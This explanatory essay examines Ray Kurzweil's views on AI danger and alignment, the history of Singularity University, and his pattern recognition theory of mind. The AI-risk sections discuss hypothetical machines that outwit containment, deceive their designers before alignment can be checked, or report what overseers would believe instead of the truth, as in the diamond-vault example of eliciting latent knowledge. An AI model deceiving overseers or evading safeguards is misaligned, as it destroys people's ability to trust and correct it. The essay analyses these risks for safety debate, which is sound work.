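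When *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called it a good book but found it puzzling that the section on dangers had scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI (Hibbard 2005, *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*). He also rejected Kurzweil's claim that no technical strategy could work. He argued that Kurzweil had shown, at most, that people can't confine a smarter machine that wants to get out, and he wanted to design machines that would not want to get around their safeguards.

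Hibbard distinguishes containment from alignment, which invalidates Kurzweil's reasoning but doesn't make the engineering easier. The designers would have to give the machine the right motives, and check that they had succeeded, before it became clever enough to deceive them. Yudkowsky's warning about getting it right the first time still applies. Hibbard also suggested building AIs that comply with regulation to help find and eliminate those that don't. Kurzweil proposes the same remedy for germs and nanobots, and it works only while the compliant machines are at least as capable as the others.

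### Asilomar and the turn to politics

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and, according to Burden and colleagues, drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought concern about the danger of AI to a wider public. On 19 December that year, TIME published Kurzweil's essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, introducing it with the line "Two great thinkers see danger in AI". In the argument with Joy, Kurzweil had often defended the warnings against people who thought the dangers were imaginary, but now he was reassuring people who took them seriously.

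In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. Kurzweil gave a talk in the session on whether and how people would create human-level AI, alongside Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. He also joined a panel on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

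Kurzweil said on the panel that technologists should do all they can to make AI safe but can't solve the problem by technology alone, according to *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, a partial transcript from the Trustless Computing Association, a campaign group. He asked the audience to imagine that they had built the safest AI possible and then let the political system become totalitarian. An ethicist who attended told the Future of Life Institute that this surprised him, and summarized it as a warning that people would still have to guard against abuse of power even if AI were perfect.

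In 2005 Kurzweil thought technical safeguards would fail because the machine would outwit them. On the panel he argued instead that even successful safeguards would not be enough, because a tyrant could own a perfectly obedient machine. The later argument is sound, but it applies only to AI that people can control.

The conference produced 23 principles for AI research, and Kurzweil later wrote that he had been "actively involved" in creating the guidelines.

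33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) lists Kurzweil as a signatory of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), alongside the leading AI researchers Hassabis, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Several of the principles fit awkwardly with what he wrote before and afterward.

| Principle | What the signers endorsed | Kurzweil's own view |
|---|---|---|
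| 10 | Designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous AI keeps to human values | No absolute protection is possible (2005) |
| 16 | Humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI | The meaning of "human" will blur from the 2030s (2024) |
| 22 | AI that improves or copies itself needs strict safety and control measures | A greater intelligence will get around such measures (2005) |
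| 23 | People should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | The open market is the best setting for its development (2005) |

The principles are broad statements of what ought to happen, and people can sign them while disagreeing about how, or whether, anyone could carry them out. Still, Kurzweil's signature alone would suggest that he is much more confident about controlling AI than he appears in his books.

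That September, he told *Fortune* that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were "potentially existential risks". Lev-Ram (2017) reports in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* that he was optimistic because, in his view, technology has historically helped us more than it has hurt us. In 2024 he added that when he was a child, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and it didn't happen.

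Neither fact is much evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a disaster that killed everyone. The nuclear example is also weaker than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of reaching 2024 without one. Our survival is some evidence of restraint, but it could also be largely luck.

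### The 2024 essay and its one alignment method

Kurzweil (2024) begins *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a Time essay adapted from his latest book, with weapons. The United States had urged other countries to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Kurzweil asks how much discretion an AI should have if people authorize it to stop an incoming nuclear attack, since any AI general enough to do that could also launch one. He doubts that a country would keep to a ban on autonomous weapons if its enemies did not. He also says that "human control" will become harder to define once people start thinking partly with machines.

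Kurzweil concludes that people should stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI and work on making AI safe and aligned with human wellbeing. In 2005 he had mostly left this task to the market and the moral health of society.

The essay gives little detail on how to do it. Kurzweil praises the Asilomar principles on transparency, which hold that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and get an explanation of any part it plays in a court's decision. He sees their influence in the voluntary commitments AI companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order a few months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

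Kurzweil also argues that transparency is not enough. If a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, even the best player in the world would not fully understand the explanation. He expects the same of most decisions by a superintelligent AI.

The only alignment method Kurzweil names is "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows rather than what they would like to hear. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the locks and predicts what the camera will show. If a thief taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the AI's internal model might include the theft, while a person watching the screen would still see a diamond.

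Researchers could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" using cases in which they know the truth. The AI could answer all of these cases correctly either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the screen would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the person has been fooled, and then the trainers don't know the right answer either.

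A solution would partly get around the Go problem, because people can use an honest answer to a simple question without following the reasoning behind it. It would also be the kind of technical strategy Kurzweil had called unworkable. It resembles what Hibbard asked for, since it tries to make the machine honest instead of confining it. But Kurzweil himself says researchers are still trying to develop such techniques, so the work is worth funding but doesn't yet provide a safeguard.

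### The merger as a safety argument

Kurzweil's larger argument does not depend on any particular method. He argues that AI will reflect human values because it develops within the human economy, where people build it to solve human problems and companies have strong incentives to make it beneficial, since customers must accept each step. He expects people to connect their brains to AI from the 2030s, and their thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. There would then be no separate population of machines to turn against humanity. In 2024 he said AI will reflect our values because "it will *be* us", and in 2006 he made the same point by saying that this was not an alien invasion.

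Kurzweil's argument describes a safe outcome, but his own dates leave a dangerous period before it. If a machine equals one human brain in 2029 and its power doubles every sixteen months, the pace in his 2024 book, it would be about 180 times as powerful as a brain by 2039. A person whose machine part was two or three times as powerful as their biological part would count as "largely nonbiological" and still face machines about fifty times more powerful. *„Profetul” singularității*, a summary of his timetable by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, puts the redesign of the human body and brain later still, in the 2040s and 2050s.

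People might keep up by using more computing through the link. But to match that machine in 2039, a person would have to do more than 99 percent of their thinking outside the brain. It is hard to say whether the result would be an enhanced human or an AI with a human attached, and the safety argument holds only if it is an enhanced human.

Kurzweil could reply that the early machines will only match humans, that progress will be gradual, and that civilization will have time to adapt, which is reasonable if he is right about the speed. But software is easy to copy, so a company with one human-level system could soon run many copies of it, and Kurzweil himself allowed for very rapid self-improvement in his 2006 article.

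Hibbard's main objection was to the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. He asked, "which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get it first and to decide whether everyone else got it later. The gaps in intelligence between people could then exceed the gap between people and their pets. He added that one could make the same argument about nuclear weapons, which humans also build and control, yet nobody would leave those to the market.

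In 2024 Kurzweil proposed spreading access to AI widely enough that it would serve everyone's values, not just those of a few. This would make a single tyrant less likely, but it would also give powerful tools to people who want to do harm, and he acknowledges that AI will enhance people's intelligence whatever their values. In 2005 he had wanted scientists to restrict access to the 1918 flu genome to keep it from people who might misuse it. Broad distribution is the right policy if AI helps defenders more than attackers, but he offers little beyond his general optimism to show that it does.

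Yudkowsky and Bostrom raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if everyone had equal access. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as Burden and colleagues describe it, is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system that is asked to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. People would have built that machine for an ordinary human purpose, but its goal would still be fatal because they specified only one of the things they wanted.

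Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI starts from the same difficulty. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on moral philosophy and psychology to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. If that is right, AI will not acquire our values just because our society builds it.

Kurzweil had unintentionally supplied an example of his own. His 2005 program for defense opens with a joke by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who says that we essentially come from goldfish but didn't turn around and kill them all, and that the AIs might feed us once a week. Humans did evolve from fish, and we treat fish according to our interests, which has often been very bad for them.

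The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that some ways of building AI carry over human values much better than others. According to the online summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an AI created by extending a simulated human brain would at least start with something like our values. Kurzweil expected engineers to build AI by studying the brain, so in 2005 he had a better case than his critics allowed.

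Language models took a different route, but they learn from an enormous record of what people have said and cared about. This makes them much less alien than the paperclip machine, which supports Kurzweil's view. But a system can predict what people value without valuing it, and the record includes plenty of cruelty and deceit. The market doesn't reliably correct these problems either. Kurzweil himself warns that AI systems may increasingly tell us what they think we want to hear, and customers often like hearing it.

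Using the merger as protection is also circular, because connecting your brain to an AI is safe only if the AI is already trustworthy. People would have to solve the alignment problem before merging, or they would be giving an untrustworthy system access to their thoughts. The merger might still help people keep up with machines that are already aligned.

### His case against a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but Kurzweil did not. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, a short letter dated April, Kurzweil (2023) called the GPT-4 criterion too vague to be practical. He added that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't,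 and that a pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. Singularity Group (2023), a company he co-founded, issued the same statement to the press on 9 May.

He was right that the threshold was vague, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4, and "more powerful" could refer to size, test scores or something else. But a more precise rule can fix this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is measurable, though it goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model trained three years later could match one at the threshold with an eighth of the computing.

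The coordination problem is his strongest reason against a pause. Even if every lab preferred that all of them pause, each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. That is a good reason not to pause alone, but the signers had addressed all labs, so his objection is really that they had no way to make everyone comply. Kurzweil worries about the same race in his 2024 essay, writing that competition between military powers could lead them to neglect alignment. If so, the difficulty of coordinating is a reason to work on the problem.

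Kurzweil didn't give the numbers needed to judge how much the lost benefits matter. Suppose advanced AI would eventually save ten million lives a year and a six-month pause delayed all of that by six months. Five million people would die who would otherwise have been saved. With eight billion people alive, and counting only them, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. Someone should favor the pause if they think six months of safety research could do that, and oppose it if they think the labs would waste the time. Kurzweil didn't say which he thought.

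He wrote that people could address the signers' concerns in "a more tailored way", but the letter doesn't describe one. His 2005 book suggests what he might accept, since it allowed for temporary moratoriums if they were well defined and targeted. A six-month halt at an undefined level of power doesn't meet those criteria, but a halt on one dangerous kind of training, with stated conditions for resuming, might.

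Kurzweil has also doubted that debate or regulation can hold technology back at all. In the 2005 book he compared controversies such as the one over stem cells to stones in a stream, with progress rushing around them. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, by a blogger who signs as Alan, quotes him as saying in January 2020 that ethical debates had not held up any of these technologies for even a week, but gives no source. The quotation contradicts the 2005 book, where Kurzweil describes the ten-month pause in genetic engineering and complains that activists had delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent blindness, by at least five years. Although he regretted that delay, it shows that determined opponents can slow a technology down.

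The proposals of 2026 differ from the one he rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Neither company offered to slow down alone, which Kurzweil's coordination argument would predict. But Amodei treats coordination as something to negotiate, whereas Kurzweil, in his letter, treats its absence as a reason not to try.

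In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a more ambitious plan, which calls for a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Verification, if it works, would address the worry about falling behind. But the lost benefits would be much greater. On the same assumptions as before, a ten-year delay would result in 100 million lost lives, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.25 percentage points to save as many. A slowdown that still let medical uses of existing AI spread would result in fewer lost lives.

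Journalists still consult Kurzweil on these questions. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* presented the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Kurzweil and Altman, on the Singularity and on whether AI can be good.

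## What was Singularity University, and what became of it?

Singularity University was an unaccredited school in Silicon Valley that taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-improving technologies. Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 as a nonprofit, and it opened with a summer program for graduate students. It later became a for-profit company that mainly sells courses to business leaders. It also uses the name Singularity Group, under which it issued Kurzweil's 2023 statement against a pause in AI development.

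### Who founded it, and who paid

The idea for Singularity University came from Diamandis, who had helped launch the International Space University, a summer program for people from all space-related fields, in 1987. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012), he read *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in Chile and passed it to Robert Richards, a co-founder of the space program. The two men considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to that program, then decided the ideas were broad enough for a separate school. In Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), Diamandis says that he approached Kurzweil in late 2007 and that Kurzweil understood at once.

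The founders held a conference on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and the school leased space in the center's research park. NASA's announcement of the lease listed Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as one of the founders. NASA (2009) then clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and that he and his staff had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it.

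Google gave $1 million, according to Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U*. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis named Google and the venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders. Google co-founder Larry Page said on the school's website that he would want to be there if he were a student.

Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009 and became its chancellor, but he seems to have had little to do with running it. Salim Ismail, formerly head of Yahoo's in-house incubator, ran the school and admitted during the first summer that he had read none of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil came to campus for the opening week and for graduation. At a 2012 course he gave the opening address as a hologram, from his home in Boston.

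Richards told Popular Science that the founders had weighed the pros and cons of the name, including the risk that people would call the school "the Church of Ray". The magazine's reporter concluded that the link to Kurzweil was mainly a marketing tool to attract attention and good teachers. That is a little unfair to Kurzweil, whose argument about exponential growth ran through the teaching as well as the publicity.

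### What the students learned

About 1,200 people applied for the first nine-week program, in the summer of 2009, and the school accepted 40 from 13 countries. Tuition was $25,000, though about two dozen students had scholarships. Diamandis had told the Los Angeles Times to expect about 120 students a year (*Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, 2009), but the next class had 80.

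For the first three weeks the students heard ten hours of lectures a day on ten fields, from AI and nanotechnology to law and finance. Their teachers included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, and Ralph Merkle, whose broadcast architecture Kurzweil had recommended as a safeguard against runaway nanobots. Each student then specialized in one field for three weeks. Teams spent the last three weeks on a project, and there were no tests or papers.

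The school's publications repeatedly use the terms "exponential technologies" and "grand challenges." Exponential technologies are those whose performance for a given price keeps multiplying, as computing's did on Kurzweil's charts. Grand challenges are problems on the scale of hunger or dirty water. Students were supposed to apply the technologies to the challenges, and each team had to propose something that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years.

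That target is very hard to reach. To grow from 1,000 customers to a billion in ten years, a business has to double its customers about twenty times, or once every six months. If it doubles once a year, which would be excellent growth for most companies, it ends up with about a million.

The four teams of 2009 mostly chose technology that already existed. Getaround's founders wanted people to rent out their idle cars, and in one weekend the team wrote an iPhone app that could find, unlock and start a car. One of them explained that transportation, unlike cancer or poverty, was a problem they knew how to approach. Xidar planned to use smartphones in disaster relief, and One Global Voice wanted to build services for the older phone networks common in poor countries. Acasa proposed printing houses out of concrete.

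Every team showed an exponential curve in its final presentation, but the curve suited the phone projects better than the houses. A cheaper computer can control Acasa's house printer, but the builder still needs concrete, and the printer could not yet make a roof or a foundation.

Some classes stayed closer to Kurzweil's forecasts. Melanie Swan, a hedge fund manager who taught forecasting, told students that a full simulation of the human brain should be possible by 2018, but nobody has made one yet.

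### How the forecast became management advice

Kurzweil saw the school as a way to persuade influential people in important industries that technology was changing faster than they expected. His own forecast of superhuman intelligence requires the exponential trend to continue for decades, but an executive needs it to last only as long as a business plan. At the launch, the German computer magazine Computerwoche quoted a statement in which Diamandis offered chief executives a "forward looking radar" for the next five to ten years.

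The claim that some technologies become cheap sooner than most companies expect can be useful even to a manager who rejects everything Kurzweil says about 2045. It is much weaker than the claim that humans will merge with machines, and much easier to defend. Once the school taught this claim, it had little reason to teach the Singularity itself.

The founders had planned courses for executives from the start. By 2012 a three-day course cost $5,000. A Mail & Guardian reporter attended one with about 50 participants at the Fox film studios in Los Angeles. Diamandis assigned each table a grand challenge to solve. The reporter's table, which included the second-richest man in Mexico, got world hunger. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described another course, priced at $12,000. Its 80 or so students included executives from the largest American companies and senior Defense Department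 officials.

The prices help explain why the school moved toward executives. If all 80 people paid in full, the $12,000 executive course brought in $960,000. If the 2009 scholarships covered full tuition, the first graduate class brought in only about $400,000 for nine weeks of teaching. The school later began developing executive courses with INSEAD, an international business school.

A University of Maryland blogger, writing in Red Bricks and Mortarboards (2012), called Singularity University typical of "academic capitalist" education, which puts the claims of institutions, inventors and companies to new knowledge ahead of the public's. The blogger added that public universities, including Maryland, were adopting similar practices as state funding fell.

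### How much of it dealt with the danger of AI

Accounts of the courses suggest that the danger of AI got little attention. After the New York Times published a long article on the school in June 2010, Ismail replied in a blog post, *The New York Times explained* (2010), that the curriculum devoted "significant time" to the risks of accelerating technologies. He also argued, much as researchers on existential risk do, that even someone who thinks world-changing technologies unlikely should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so large. But his examples of technology going wrong were the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis. The ten fields of study included AI and robotics, as well as policy, law and ethics, but none was devoted to keeping AI under control.

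Speakers at the 2012 course in Los Angeles talked about dangers. Dan Barry, a former astronaut who taught robotics, showed videos of military robots and said that humans would eventually be too slow to control such machines, so the makers would let the machines act on their own. He thought this would lead to something like the *Terminator* films. The geneticist Craig Venter mentioned that children might make the Ebola virus. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Google's secret research laboratory, expected most jobs to disappear.

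Barry came closest to what Kurzweil had called the hardest problem, a machine smarter than people and hostile to them, but he was talking about weapons. Simon Levene, a venture capitalist taking the course, complained that the ethical and regulatory questions "are just being glossed over". He trusted neither the market nor governments to deal with them, and wanted international oversight. The ten-week program may have done better, since it had more time for such questions than a three-day course.

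The subject would have been hard to teach because Kurzweil trusted the open market more than technical safeguards. In his view, helping people start good companies was itself a contribution to safety. But if engineers could design machines without hostile motives, as Hibbard argued, the school was leaving out something its students could have worked on.

### The company and its troubles

By 2012 the school's leaders were considering a for-profit model, and Higher Ed Dive noted that California's records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. The corporation took over the school's name the following year. It is a benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

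On 15 February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of the school. It reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student and that an executive had aided a theft, as well as allegations of discrimination. It also reported that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year, and it linked the departure of 14 staff members to that loss.

The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018), disputing the order of events. He said the company had decided months earlier to suspend and redesign its summer program, that Google had reduced its funding for that program as a result, and that the 14 employees had no work during the redesign. He also said that Google was still supporting another of the company's projects, and that many of the allegations concerned a predecessor organization and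 people who had left.

Nail's account of the funding is plausible, though it is the company's own version. His answer to the allegations of misconduct is weaker, because he cited outside audits of the company's employment practices, which would not necessarily cover a teacher's treatment of a student. He had also been in charge since about 2011, before the for-profit company replaced the nonprofit.

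The company had just attracted new investors, including Boeing, in a $32 million round. Its troubles continued, and in November 2019 Nail left and the company announced more job cuts. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019) reproduces part of a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source said that about 60 people were losing their jobs and that many of them heard the news while attending a company conference in Athens. The company had also moved out of NASA's research park that year.

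Steve Leonard, who had run a Singapore government-backed investor in technology start-ups, became chief executive in May 2020, according to Asian Scientist's *SGInnovate's Founding CEO To Lead Singularity University*. In early 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that Diamandis had led a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica for a group the company owned, which violated the local stay-at-home order. The coronavirus spread among the participants, and the magazine later reported that Diamandis had tried to sell them treatments that a Stanford professor of law and medicine called quackery.

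### What it sells now

In August 2025, Singularity University announced that it would sell online courses starting at $449 (Singularity University, 2025). Diamandis teaches the 15-hour introductory course. The company's president, Aaron Vaccaro, has led it since 2023. Its partners abroad also hold conferences called Singularity Summits, a name that Yudkowsky's institute used first.

In June 2026 the company's South African partner relaunched the executive program as a course on adopting AI. Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* describes four full-day sessions in Johannesburg over twelve months. The second, in the week of 5 October 2026, covers AI strategy and "governance frameworks", meaning how a company oversees its own use of AI. This is a practical management question, separate from whether anyone can control a system more intelligent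 than its makers.

### Education or promotion?

A blogger who writes as Socrates gave the best-known summary of the case against the school in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Socrates, 2015), a talk at a meeting organized by its Dutch branch. He argued that the school was neither a university nor about the singularity. Nail phoned him about a day and a half after he posted the talk and told him that some of his points were good and some bad, without saying which.

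Socrates was right that it was not a university in the usual sense, and largely right that its courses were not about the singularity. Kurzweil told the 2012 class that the singularity was less than 20 years away, but the participants spent their time on food, water and new products. The teaching may still have been good. Levene, who had an MBA from Harvard, thought he had probably learned more in three days for $5,000 than in his MBA. Almost all of the first graduate class told Popular Science that the program had exceeded their expectations. These reports are sincere, but people tend to think well of something they have paid a lot for or won a rare place in.

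The school's defenders also point to companies that started there. Ismail estimated that at least four began in the first month of the 2009 summer program, and a 2011 team founded Matternet, which makes delivery drones. Getaround, which went furthest of the 2009 projects, raised $250,000 soon after graduation. It listed its shares in New York in 2022, then closed its American car-sharing service in February 2025. None of the four original teams came close to reaching a billion people in ten years.

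It is hard to say how much credit the school deserves for the successes. Diamandis wrote that it chose its first students partly for "demonstrated entrepreneurship", and it accepted about one applicant in thirty in both 2009 and 2011. People like that tend to start companies anyway. A fair test would compare its students with the 1,160 or so applicants it turned away in 2009. The company's usual figure, 200,000 leaders "inspired" in more than 100 countries, shows how many people it has reached but not what any of them did differently.

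## What is the pattern recognition theory of mind, and does it hold up?

Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI depended on scientists working out how the brain thinks, which they could do in time only if the brain was simple enough. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argues that the brain is simpler than it looks. The book is mainly about the neocortex, which handles perception, memory and reasoning. Kurzweil claims that the whole neocortex uses one basic method to recognize, remember and predict patterns, and he calls this the pattern recognition theory of mind.

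### One module, repeated

Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, and that all the modules run the same algorithm. In his theory, each module learns a pattern, and a person builds the modules into a hierarchy by thinking.

Kurzweil's figure of 300 million modules comes from division, although he said in a 2014 talk that he had "actually counted these modules". According to Life Club's *How to Create a Mind Summary and Review*, the neocortex has about 500,000 columns (vertical blocks of tissue) with about 60,000 neurons in each. That makes 30 billion neurons, or 300 million groups of 100. In 2010, in *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*, Kurzweil spoke of a billion modules. The usual estimate for the human cortex today is about 16 billion neurons, which would give 160 million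 modules.

The theory doesn't depend on the exact number of modules, but it matters that nobody can count them directly. Kurzweil thinks they have no physical boundaries and are interwoven with their neighbors, so a neuroscientist can't identify one under a microscope.

In Kurzweil's theory, according to a summary on the website Fourmilab, the genome lays out the wiring inside each module, and learning then adjusts the strength of the connections and the links between modules. A simulated neocortex would therefore start out as ignorant as a newborn. Kurzweil made this point in Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, explaining that engineers would have to educate it as well as build it.

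Kurzweil supports the theory partly with thought experiments. Most people can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to do it backwards, which suggests to him that memories are sequences stored in order. People also find it hard to picture someone they have met only once or twice, so he doubts that the brain stores anything like photographs.

His other argument is that the genome holds too little information to specify the brain's trillions of connections one by one. In the 2010 talk he estimated that it compresses to 50 million bytes, or perhaps 25 million. Growth must therefore, he argues, repeat a compact design many times. He compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture that comes from a formula of six characters. This is a good argument for repetition, but it doesn't show that the brain repeats only one kind of part, because 25 million bytes could describe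 a thousand kinds of cell with 25,000 bytes each.

### Reading one word

In the 2014 talk *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, Kurzweil explains the mechanism with the word APPLE. The lowest-level modules respond to single strokes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. When the crossbar is there, they send a signal up to modules for whole letters. The module for A fires if it receives signals for a crossbar and two slanting lines that meet at the top. Letter modules then send signals to modules for words.

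Signals also travel down. Once the APPLE module has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal to the E modules that lowers their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they fire.

If a smear hides the bottom bar of the E in APPLE, the reader can still see the upright and the other two bars, which are three of the letter's four strokes, or 75 percent. An E module that normally needs 80 percent does not fire, while the F module does because all three of its strokes are visible. But if the expectation from above has lowered the E module's threshold to 60 percent, the E module fires too. No module exists for APPLF, so the reader sees APPLE. The first four letters also fit APPLY, but the mark has no slanting strokes, so the Y module does not fire.

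Kurzweil extends the same scheme beyond reading. He suggests that about five levels above a word, a module might recognize from a certain fabric, voice and perfume that his wife has entered the room. Ten levels higher, modules respond to irony or beauty. He thinks these modules are no more complicated than the ones for crossbars and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy below them.

As evidence for the upper levels, Kurzweil describes a 16-year-old girl who was conscious during brain surgery and laughed when the surgeons stimulated certain points on her neocortex. He concludes that these points detect humor. The case suggests that stimulating a small area can make someone laugh, but not that the area recognizes a pattern or sits at the top of a hierarchy. His reading example has much better support, from work older than his book. In 1981 the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart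 published a computer model of reading with layers for strokes, letters and words, and signals running in both directions. They tested it against experiments in which people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately inside a word than on its own.

### Mountcastle, Hawkins and speech recognition

The idea of a uniform cortex comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he pushed electrodes straight down through the cortex of cats and found that the cells along each path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He called such a group a column. He later proposed that every column does the same basic job, and that the nerves feeding into an area determine whether it handles vision or hearing. Kurzweil's modules are much smaller than columns, with hundreds in each column by his figures.

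Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the PalmPilot handheld computer, developed Mountcastle's proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004). Hawkins argued that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly predicts what comes next. He called the software version hierarchical temporal memory. Kurzweil has acknowledged the similarity to his own theory, and says the main difference is that his adds settings for each input, especially its expected size and how much that size varies.

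Those settings make more sense for speech than for print, and they trace back to Kurzweil's own products. His speech recognition company used hidden Markov models. A Markov model is a chain of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. In speech, the states are the successive sounds of a word. They are "hidden" because the computer receives only a recording and has to infer which sounds produced it. It keeps a model for every word, calculates how probable the recording would be under each model, adjusts for how likely each word is in that sentence, and picks the word with the highest score.

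A hidden Markov model must also handle people who talk at different speeds. If the program divides the recording into slices of a hundredth of a second, and a vowel has an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next slice, the vowel lasts five slices on average. At 90 percent it lasts ten. In a basic model this one probability determines both the average length and how much the length varies, so giving each input a separate setting for variability is a refinement.

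Kurzweil proposed to build a digital mind from hierarchical hidden Markov models, in which each state can contain another model, so that phrases contain words and words contain sounds. He would tune the mind's settings with genetic algorithms, which try many variants, combine the best ones and repeat. He would also add a module that searches the mind's ideas for contradictions.

Kurzweil argues that such programs are mathematically very similar to the cortex, since otherwise they would not work as well as they do. That does not follow, because different methods can solve the same problem. Aircraft, for example, fly very well without flapping their wings as birds do, and Kurzweil points out in the introduction to the same book that engineers built the whole of aviation from a small insight about air pressure over wings.

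### The critics

In the New Yorker, Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, made the most detailed case against the book. Marcus (2012), in *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, found little that was new. The hierarchy closely resembles the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and resembles Hawkins's system even more. In a review quoted by The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman likewise called the theory "only a minor variation on ideas that date back decades". Marcus concluded that Kurzweil, in trying to reverse-engineer the brain, had reverse-engineered his own companies' software.

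Kurzweil's theory could be right even if the idea is old and came from his work on scanners. Marcus's stronger complaint was that Kurzweil never built a computer model of the theory and compared it with human behavior, as McClelland and Rumelhart had done for reading. Without a model, the theory is too general to be proved wrong. Marcus wrote that rats presumably recognize patterns in a hierarchy too, but they don't talk. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel also thought the theory could not be tested. He summarized Kurzweil's plan for AI as building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn.

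Marcus also argued that hierarchical pattern recognizers did not work well in practice. Google had just trained one on images from ten million YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores, and it scored only 15.8 percent at sorting pictures into 20,000 categories. That was still about 3,000 times better than random guessing, which would score 0.005 percent.

This criticism looks much weaker now. In 2012 Marcus wrote that pattern recognizers could not come close to understanding natural language, but deep neural networks now handle it well enough that few people would put it that way. A paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, also from 2012, revived interest in these networks. Marcus acknowledged this in *Deep Learning* (2018), but still thought they would need help from other techniques. Many products now connect them to search engines and calculators, which is closer to the mixture he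 wanted.

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in March 2013. In the part that appears in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, he also notices how much the "secret of human thought" resembles Kurzweil's machines for reading words. He titled the review "Homunculism", after the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining a mind by putting smaller minds inside it. Kurzweil writes of neurons that see patterns and shout about them, but McGinn thought that only a conscious being can recognize anything. In a passage quoted in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013), he objected even to textbooks that describe parts of the brain as processing information.

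The New York Review of Books then printed a letter from Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge. Herbert agreed that Kurzweil was wrong to treat computers and brains as the same kind of thing, since both may recognize patterns but do it differently. But he insisted, against McGinn, that groups of neurons do recognize and understand things, though nobody knows how. McGinn replied by comparing neurons to a bird's wings, which enable the bird to fly but don't fly themselves.

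McGinn may be right about Kurzweil's wording, but correcting it would do little damage to the theory. "The module fires when its inputs pass a threshold" describes the same mechanism as "the module recognizes an E". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, had long argued that an explanation of a mind can include smaller minds if each is much stupider than the one it helps to explain. A crossbar detector easily meets that condition.

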